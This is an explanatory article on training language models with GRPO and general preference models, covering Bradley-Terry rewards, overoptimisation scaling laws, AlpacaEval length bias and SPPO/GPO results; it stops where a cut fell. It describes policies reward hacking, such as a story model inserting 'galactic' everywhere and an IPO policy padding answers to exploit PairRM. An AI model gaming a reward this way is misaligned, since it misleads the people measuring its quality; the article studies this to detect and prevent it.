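# General preference models as rewards for GRPO, and whether they resist reward hacking

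## What are GRPO and reward hacking, and why are open-ended tasks hard to train on?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response is scored, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Developers use GRPO mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a short story, have no such check, so the score usually comes from a second model that imitates human judgement. A language model that trains against this second model for long enough tends to find ways of raising the score without making its responses better for the reader, which is called reward hacking.

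One proposed remedy is to judge responses with a general preference model, which compares two responses directly without first scoring each one. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined such a model with a GRPO-style update in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* and reported that the resulting method resists reward hacking.

### Training from human preferences

A pretrained language model continues text. Fine-tuning it on example answers teaches it to respond to requests, but it can still be unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred.

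Developers first fit a reward model to these pairs. It reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x, y), the scalar reward. The link between numbers and preferences is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. If the two rewards are equal, it is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. The formula also assumes that all responses to a prompt can be placed on a single scale from worst to best, which general preference models don't assume.

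Next comes the policy, meaning the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π_θ is the policy and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved: take the responses that the policy now writes, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. There is a good reason to charge for it, since the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its numbers for text unlike anything in that set are closer to guesses.

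### How GRPO works

The standard algorithm for the second stage used to be proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs a value model, another network about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Comparing the actual reward with this prediction shows whether a response is better than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters, introduced GRPO, which removes the value model and estimates the expected reward from the other responses to the same prompt.

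1. The current policy writes G responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Umer and colleagues used 8.
2. A reward function scores each response, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. What comes out is the advantage, a signed number that says how strongly training should raise or lower the response's probability:

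$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

5. The policy takes a small, clipped step that makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, so the differences from the mean are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Dividing these by the standard deviation, which is the square root of 3.5 or about 1.87, gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then pushes the probability of the last response up strongly, pushes the first two down, and doesn't push the third either way. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets that response's advantage, so a good sentence in a poor answer is pushed down too.

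The clipping in the last step takes a little more notation. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big\}$$

averaged over prompts, where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. Take ε = 0.2 and the response with advantage 1.60. As ρ climbs from 1 to 1.2, the objective climbs with it. Past 1.2 it goes flat, and there is nothing more to gain from that token in this round. For a response with a negative advantage the floor is at 0.8. No single batch of samples can therefore drag the policy very far. The KL penalty sits in the objective itself here, whereas PPO pipelines usually subtract it from the reward,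 where it would get mixed into the advantages.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO uses large groups because a response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 60 therefore produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. A group whose rewards differ only slightly still gets full-sized advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step some later versions leave out.

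GRPO discards most of the information in a scalar reward and keeps how each response compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models well, since they are trained on comparisons. The comparisons may not need to be converted to a scalar at all, which is the reason to consider a general preference model.

### Tasks that a program can check, and tasks that it cannot

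When correctness is objective, the reward can simply be 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A wrong proof gets no reward, however elegant or long it is. Training with such verifiable rewards produced the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek-R1 and the models that followed it. Developers can also train with these rewards for much longer than with a preference model.

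A counsellor's reply to a distressed patient has no answer key. Two good replies may have hardly a word in common, and a unit test can't detect what makes one of them better, such as tact, timing or leaving a question unasked. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studies this task along with creative writing. It discusses the main alternative to a preference model, a rubric, which is a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric. A preference model can pick up qualities that nobody managed to write down, along with anything else that correlated with people's choices, such as length or a confident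 tone, and the policy will learn to produce those too.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a true reward and a proxy, the stand-in that training actually uses. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the average totals that a policy π collects under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if that set contains two policies π and π′ with

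$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change in behavior raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Omitting something from the proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

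The condition is stricter for policies that choose at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. No learned reward model will meet that condition. But a pair counts as hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, whether or not training would make that change. They acknowledge that this definition is conservative, and that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimisation. For any realistic reward model, the useful question is therefore how far training can go before quality suffers.

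A system can also reward hack by exploiting its environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from poorly constrained environments, where the scoring is reasonable but the system finds a bug that lets it skip the challenge. A policy that only writes responses for a reward model to score has little environment to exploit, so nearly all the trouble is in the reward signal.

### How true quality rises and then falls

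*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how real quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge responses at every step would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on part of those labels, and the rest were held back for testing. The policy then optimised a proxy, while the gold model, which the policy never trained on, scored its true quality. The study is four years old and used models from the GPT-3 family, so its numbers are out of date, but later work still copies its design.

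At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to this, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), which bends down more slowly. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores.

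Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never turn down, so the cause must be more systematic. The KL penalty also helped less than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

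Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Letting the policy move further than log M supports brings no more real gain and risks over-optimising the proxy. The logarithm is sobering. Taken at face value, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by about 17%. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's responses, not GRPO, so this is a guide to the shape of the problem more than a forecast for any particular run.

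Outside such laboratory set-ups there is no true score to plot, so the working test for reward hacking is to track both the reward and an outside measure that the policy is not optimising. If the reward keeps rising during training while the outside measure declines, the policy is reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues applied this test when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model on a reward model for short stories. Its score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and had dropped to 54.8 by the last step, with the reward still rising. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

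### AlpacaEval 2.0 and the trouble with model judges

The outside measure is therefore crucial. Ideally it is a gold judge, an evaluator that is stronger than the reward model and isn't used in training. For open-ended chat, a common choice is AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. The model under test answers each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, gives the probability that the model's answer is better than a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means the model is level with the baseline.

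The raw win rate is easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for as much detail as possible instead of a concise answer. Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with one term for the model, one for how hard the instruction is, and one for the difference in length. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the average, which gives the length-controlled win rate.

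| Prompt given to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

That is a large improvement, but a swing of almost ten points remains. The corrected ranking of models also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had been through preference training lost the most places, as one would expect if they had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

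AlpacaEval results usually include an average length, almost certainly in characters, although the documentation does not define the unit. The only length threshold in the documentation, used to decide when one answer is significantly longer than another, is 30 characters. The documentation also limits responses to 2,000 tokens, yet Dubois and colleagues list models with average lengths of 2,521 and 2,616, which would be impossible in tokens. An average of 1,600 is therefore a few hundred words.

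Correcting for length does not remove the judge's other biases. According to AlpacaEval's own documentation, automatic judges favour lists, give more weight to style than to factual content, and prefer models similar to themselves. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If nearly all of a model's answers are long, the corrected figure may be badly off. Human labels do not easily solve these problems either. On AlpacaEval's set of human judgements, always picking the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human and 69.2% for the GPT-4 judge of the first AlpacaEval.

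If a policy's benchmark score falls while its reward rises, that is good evidence of reward hacking. A steady or rising benchmark score is weaker evidence that the policy isn't hacking, because the benchmark's judge and the reward model may share a weakness, and a policy that exploits it will score higher on both.

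## How does a general preference model score a pair of responses?

Some patterns of preference don't fit the single scale that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general preference model (GPM) that can represent them with about the same amount of computation.

The simplest such pattern is an intransitive cycle, in which people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A scalar reward can't represent this cycle because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Zhang and colleagues point out in their conference slides that if the three preferences are equally strong, Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same reward. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Any ranking of the responses gets at most two of the three pairs right.

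Scalar rewards also constrain preferences that don't form a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each reward gap is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so A has to beat C 88% of the time. If people choose A over C only 75% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three figures.

### Building the score

A GPM scores a pair in four steps.

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response. A small output layer turns the model's final internal state into 2k numbers, the response's embedding, and rescales them so that the embedding has length 1.
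2. The 2k numbers form k pairs, (a₁, b₁) to (a_k, b_k). Each pair is a point in a plane and makes up one preference dimension.
3. Another output layer, the gate, reads only the prompt x and produces a weight λ_l(x) of zero or more for each dimension l.
4. For responses i and j, the model multiplies the numbers crosswise in each dimension, subtracts, and adds up the weighted results:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \lambda_1(x)\,\big(b_{i,1}\,a_{j,1} - a_{i,1}\,b_{j,1}\big) + \dots + \lambda_k(x)\,\big(b_{i,k}\,a_{j,k} - a_{i,k}\,b_{j,k}\big)$$

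This is the pairwise score. Swapping the two responses reverses its sign, and a response scores exactly 0 against itself. Zhang and colleagues write the same sum as a matrix product:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = v_i^\top D(x)\, R\, D(x)\, v_j, \qquad \text{each block of } R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where v_i is the embedding of response i and D(x) holds the square roots of the weights. Each 2-by-2 block of R turns one response's point through a quarter circle before the model takes the dot product with the other's.

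The logistic function σ then converts the score into a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)/\tau\big)$$

The temperature τ sets how sharply the probability responds to the score. Zhang and colleagues call it β and set it to 0.1, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

For a recorded pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the training loss is

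$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)/\tau\big)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with s/τ in place of the difference between two rewards. If the data record a proportion, such as 70% of people preferring the first response, the loss becomes a weighted average over the two possible outcomes. Training needs only ordinary preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dimensions may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness, correctness or style, but nothing in the loss ties a dimension to any of them.

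### A cycle on a circle

With k = 1 and a weight of 1, every response is a point on a circle of radius 1, and the score is the sine of the angle between the two points:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Suppose response A is at 0° on a circle, B is at 120° and C is at 240°. B is then 120° ahead of A, C is 120° ahead of B, and A is 120° ahead of C. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with a score of 0.866. At τ = 1, that score corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. Some of the paper's formulas have the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the cycle.

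Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a GPM with k = 1 can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. A response beats another only if it is ahead of it on the circle by less than 180°, so all the responses it beats must lie within one half of the circle, and the members of a cycle never do. The limitation is serious because a prompt could easily have three flawed answers that people rank in a cycle and one good answer that everyone prefers.

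With a second preference dimension, the good answer can beat A, B and C while they still form a cycle. The cycle stays in the first dimension, with the good answer at its centre, where it ties with all three. In the second dimension, A, B and C share one point, so they tie with each other, and the good answer is a quarter turn ahead, so it beats all three. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 shrinks the scores but doesn't change which response wins.

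Huang and colleagues also argue that for any fixed k, some cycle prevents the model from representing an overall winner. But their example fixes the positions of the cycle's members in advance, and with two or more dimensions, the arrangement just described can produce the same scores. The example is therefore better evidence that training could produce a poor arrangement than that no good one exists. They propose adding an ordinary scalar reward to the GPM score, so that one part of the model handles overall quality and the other handles cycles.

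### Does the model include Bradley-Terry?

Zhang and colleagues present the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of their general preference model. In this case, k = 1 and each response has the embedding (r, c), where r is its scalar reward and c is the same constant for every response. With the appropriate sign, the score reduces to c(r_i − r_j), the difference in rewards multiplied by c.

However, the models in the main experiments rescale every embedding to length 1, which this construction generally doesn't allow. Length 1 means r² + c² = 1, so with c fixed, r can only be ±√(1 − c²). A GPM with k = 1 and unit length can still come close to Bradley-Terry by keeping all the responses on a short arc, because the sine of a small angle almost equals the angle itself. At 20°, the two differ by about 2%. With k = 2, the match can be exact for rewards within a limited range, because the second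 dimension can supply the remaining length.

Unit length also limits how far the model's probabilities can be from 0.5. If all the weights are 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so at τ = 1 every probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The model couldn't assign a probability of 0.99 to a preference that 99 out of 100 people share. Setting τ to 0.1 widens the range of s/τ to between −10 and 10, which allows probabilities from 0.00005 to 0.99995. In the cycle above, each probability would rise from 0.70 to more than 0.999. The gate can also widen the range by giving some dimensions weights above 1.

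### What the model can express in principle

Zhang and colleagues proved that this form of score can represent any pattern of preference over a finite set of responses. For any table of pairwise scores among n responses in which swapping two responses reverses the sign, there are embeddings with n preference dimensions that reproduce the table exactly.

The proof constructs the coordinates directly. Each response has its own dimension, in which its a-coordinate is 1 and every other response's is 0. Its b-coordinates hold half of its score against each of the other responses. When the formula combines responses i and j, half of the score comes from i's coordinates and half from j's, which add up to the entry in the table. A second theorem shows that n/2 dimensions are enough when n is even.

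In these theorems, the number of dimensions grows with the number of responses, and the embeddings can have any length. The trained models use only one to four dimensions, however many responses are possible, and their embeddings have length 1. We therefore need experiments to find out how much of people's preferences such a small model captures.

The mathematics is older than language models. In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of utility that replaces the difference between two separate utilities with a single function of both options, which changes sign when the options are swapped. In 2019 David Balduzzi and colleagues used the k = 1 formula as the payoff of a "disc game", where each player picks a point in a disc. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score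 to study how quickly a policy can learn from comparisons, with a broader family of functions in place of the logistic one.

### Why not read both responses together?

A more obvious way to model preferences is to put both responses into one input and train a language model to predict the winner, as PairRM (2023) does. PairRM can represent cycles because its predictions for different pairs don't have to be consistent with one another.

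The disadvantage is that comparing K responses with one another takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the model, or twice that if each pair appears in both orders. A GPM runs the language model once per response, and the remaining arithmetic involves only a few numbers per pair. A GRPO group of 8 responses therefore takes 8 runs instead of 28, and a group of 64 takes 64 instead of 2,016.

A language model processes text from left to right, so its prediction can also change when the two responses swap places. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. A GPM's formula makes its predictions consistent in either order, so the model doesn't have to learn this in training.

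The tradeoff is that a GPM processes each response separately, so it can't check a claim in one against a claim in the other. Everything relevant to the comparison has to fit into the 2k numbers it computes for each response.

### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench tests whether a preference model picks the better of two responses in four areas: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models and GPMs on about 80,000 preference pairs, starting from language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds from scratch on the same dataset. They also used RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses.

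| Test | Parameters | Bradley-Terry | GPM, k = 1 | GPM, best k tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 2 billion | 74.85 | 80.33 | 82.29 (k = 3) |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.90 (k = 4) |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 2 billion | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.99 (k = 1) |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.14 (k = 1) |
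| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 2 billion | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 (k = 2) |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.08 (k = 1) |

The gain of 7.44 points at 2 billion parameters is the most striking result in the original paper, but it mostly disappears in the replication. The Bradley-Terry model scored almost five points higher in the replication, while the GPM with k = 1 scored about the same both times. Temperature may be part of the reason, because the Bradley-Terry loss that Zhang and colleagues give has none, while Huang and colleagues divided every model's score by 0.1, including Bradley-Terry's. At 8 billion parameters, both papers report a gain of around one point, and on RewardBench 2 the models score nearly the same.

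The original gains were also uneven. At 2 billion parameters, the best GPM scored about 12 points higher than Bradley-Terry on each of the two chat sections but slightly lower on safety. At 8 billion, it scored slightly lower on both safety and reasoning. The comparison also slightly favors the GPM, because its reported score is the best from several values of k, while Bradley-Terry has only one result.

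RewardBench can't test whether cycles matter. Each question has one better response and one worse one, so a scalar reward could in principle get every question right. The GPM's advantage on RewardBench therefore comes from something other than its ability to represent cycles.

### Results on artificial cycles

To test the models directly on cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI model rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on some criterion. Each of these comparisons became a preference pair. The GPM predicted 100% of the test pairs correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

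This confirms that training can produce the circular arrangement, but the test was easy. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 instances, training ran for 50 epochs, and the test pairs recombined responses from training. The cycles also came from changing the criterion between comparisons, so they aren't evidence that any single judge has circular preferences. Zhang and colleagues add some UltraFeedback examples that they say form cycles without a change of criterion, but these are too few to show how common such cycles are.

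Huang and colleagues made the test harder by adding a fourth response that beat the other three. The GPM with k = 1 failed to learn the cycle, as their theorem predicts. With k = 2 it first learned to recognise the winner, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and only then learned the cycle.

### How often are preferences intransitive?

Several papers measure how often AI judges give contradictory preferences when comparing three responses to the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses AlpacaEval's instructions, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses UltraFeedback, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions.

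| Judge | Intransitive judgements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

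A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is close to that, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell the responses apart. GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles most often when the three responses came from models of similar quality. Xu and colleagues also traced some of the cycles to position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Many of these cycles are therefore probably errors, which a good preference model shouldn't reproduce. All of these judges are now well behind the best models, which may have different rates.

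The evidence for cycles in human preferences is weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choices, but they don't measure how often human annotators produce cycles when comparing a language model's responses.

Preference data can contain cycles even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Datasets for reward models usually pool many annotators, so these cycles are a better argument for a GPM than inconsistency within one annotator. A GPM that represents the responses as three points 120° apart, with a weight of 0.8, reproduces these majorities almost exactly at τ = 1, while Bradley-Terry predicts a tie for every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*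 (2026) offers a similar explanation for language models, whose apparently contradictory preferences may come from switching between several consistent rankings.

Cycles seem to matter little in the largest body of human votes, which comes from Chatbot Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection, although the votes didn't support a complete ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fitted general preference models to Arena votes, with one embedding per language model, and found that they gained almost nothing on held-out votes. A cycle in such data would also be hard to interpret, because pooling votes across people and prompts can create one, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns in its search for cyclic patterns in 15,001 decisive votes.

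Arena votes rank whole language models, however, while a GPM compares responses to one prompt. Cycles between individual responses can cancel out over many prompts, as Xu and colleagues saw with GPT-4 Turbo. It contradicted itself on single instructions, but they found no cycle among the overall win rates of 20 models when they averaged its judgements over both orders of each pair. The Arena results therefore don't rule out cycles within a GRPO group, where all the responses answer the same prompt and come from the same policy. Those responses are likely to be close in quality, which is when GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself most.

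## What happened when policies were first trained on a general preference model?

RewardBench tests how well a preference model judges a fixed set of responses, but reward hacking only appears once a policy trains against those judgements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also trained policies this way in *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models*, the first version of their GPM paper. They used two methods, each with a few long rounds of training. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) fits the policy to estimated win rates, and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO) fits it to average pairwise scores.

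### Fitting the policy to win rates

SPPO comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. One round goes as follows.

1. A frozen copy of the current policy, π_t, writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. A preference model compares each response with all five, including itself, which counts as a tie. The average probability of winning is the response's estimated win rate.
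3. For each prompt, the researchers keep only the responses that the preference model scored highest and lowest on average.
4. The policy trains on these to minimise

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become since the round began, and the term with η is its target. Suppose a response beats the other four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Averaging these with 0.5 for the tie with itself gives a win rate of 0.7, so the target is 0.2η. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, which makes the target 200 and would require the response to become e²⁰⁰ times as likely. One pass over the prompts at a small learning rate won't come close to that. In practice, the target determines the strength and direction of the updates. Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO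 resembles a policy gradient method whose reward is the win rate and whose baseline is ½.

A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), argues that these win-rate margins are uncalibrated and adjusts them based on how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

Wu and colleagues first tested SPPO with PairRM, the small model that reads both responses together. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which also train on a winner and a loser but control only the gap between their log-ratios. DPO can widen that gap by making the loser less likely while hardly changing the winner. SPPO gives each response its own target. After three rounds, starting from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval 2.0 results were:

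| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| DPO | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |

The IPO run looks like reward hacking. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 23.78 after the first round to 20.06 after the third, while its average length rose from 1,693 to 2,760. PairRM still preferred each new IPO policy to the one before, and preferred the final one to SPPO's. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. PairRM never gives a response a scalar reward and can represent cyclic preferences, but these properties weren't enough to prevent hacking.

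SPPO did better with the same preference model, PairRM, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to stronger regularisation. They also argue that SPPO hadn't over-optimised PairRM, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses still improved the final policy's length-controlled win rate by 3.6 points. PairRM's judgements were therefore still useful on those responses, but further training could have changed this.

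One side experiment suggests that length mattered for SPPO too. Estimating each PairRM win rate from five responses instead of two raised the final raw win rate from 28.22 to 31.02, but the length-controlled rate only from 28.26 to 28.53. The answers were also about 200 characters longer, so the more precise estimates seem to have mostly made the policy wordier.

### From win rates to average scores

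GPO keeps the rounds but replaces the win rate with the average of the pairwise scores:

$$\hat s(y_i\succ\pi_t\mid x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(y_i\succ y_k\mid x)$$

The policy then minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\frac1\beta\,\hat s(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\Big)^2$$

A smaller β makes the targets larger. The full derivation also subtracts a normalising constant from the score. Zhang and colleagues set this constant to zero because the scores shrink as the policy approaches an equilibrium with itself.

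Scores separate big wins more than probabilities do. When a response's probability of winning rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its score at τ = 1 rises from 4.6 to 6.9. GPO therefore pushes harder than SPPO toward responses that the preference model rates as overwhelmingly better, whether or not those ratings are correct.

GPO's average score is closely related to GRPO's advantage. Under Bradley-Terry, each pairwise score is a difference between two rewards, so the average is

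$$\hat s(y_i\succ\pi_t\mid x)=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)$$

This is the GRPO advantage before dividing by the standard deviation. A GPM's average scores also sum to zero across the group, because every win for one response is an equal loss for another.

However, averaging can hide a cycle of preferences. In the cycle of three responses described earlier, each response wins once by 0.866 and loses once by 0.866, so all three averages are zero. GPO then doesn't change their probabilities, just as it wouldn't if a Bradley-Terry model had given them equal rewards. The cycle affects training only when the group contains its members in unequal numbers. If A appears twice, for instance, the response that beats A gets a positive average. Because GPO reduces the GPM's several dimensions to one number per response, we can't learn from it what training on the separate dimensions would do.

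### What the frozen policy does

In both methods, π_t generates the responses, serves as the opponent and is the baseline for measuring changes in probability. A response with an average score of zero has a target of zero, so the loss favors keeping its probability unchanged. This discourages large changes within a round. But the next round starts from the newly trained policy, and nothing in the loss keeps that policy close to the original model, while GRPO's KL penalty usually measures divergence from the same model throughout training.

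GRPO also samples new responses at every step, while SPPO and GPO sample once per round. Wu and colleagues call SPPO "semi-online" for this reason. If the policy starts padding its answers halfway through a round, the preference model doesn't score the padded answers until the next round. Three rounds of GPO are therefore a milder test of a preference model than a long GRPO run, because the policy has few chances to find a weakness and build on it.

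### AlpacaEval 2.0: more wins, longer answers

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with each method, using Bradley-Terry models and GPMs of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Lengths are in characters, as Wu and colleagues label them in one of their AlpacaEval tables.

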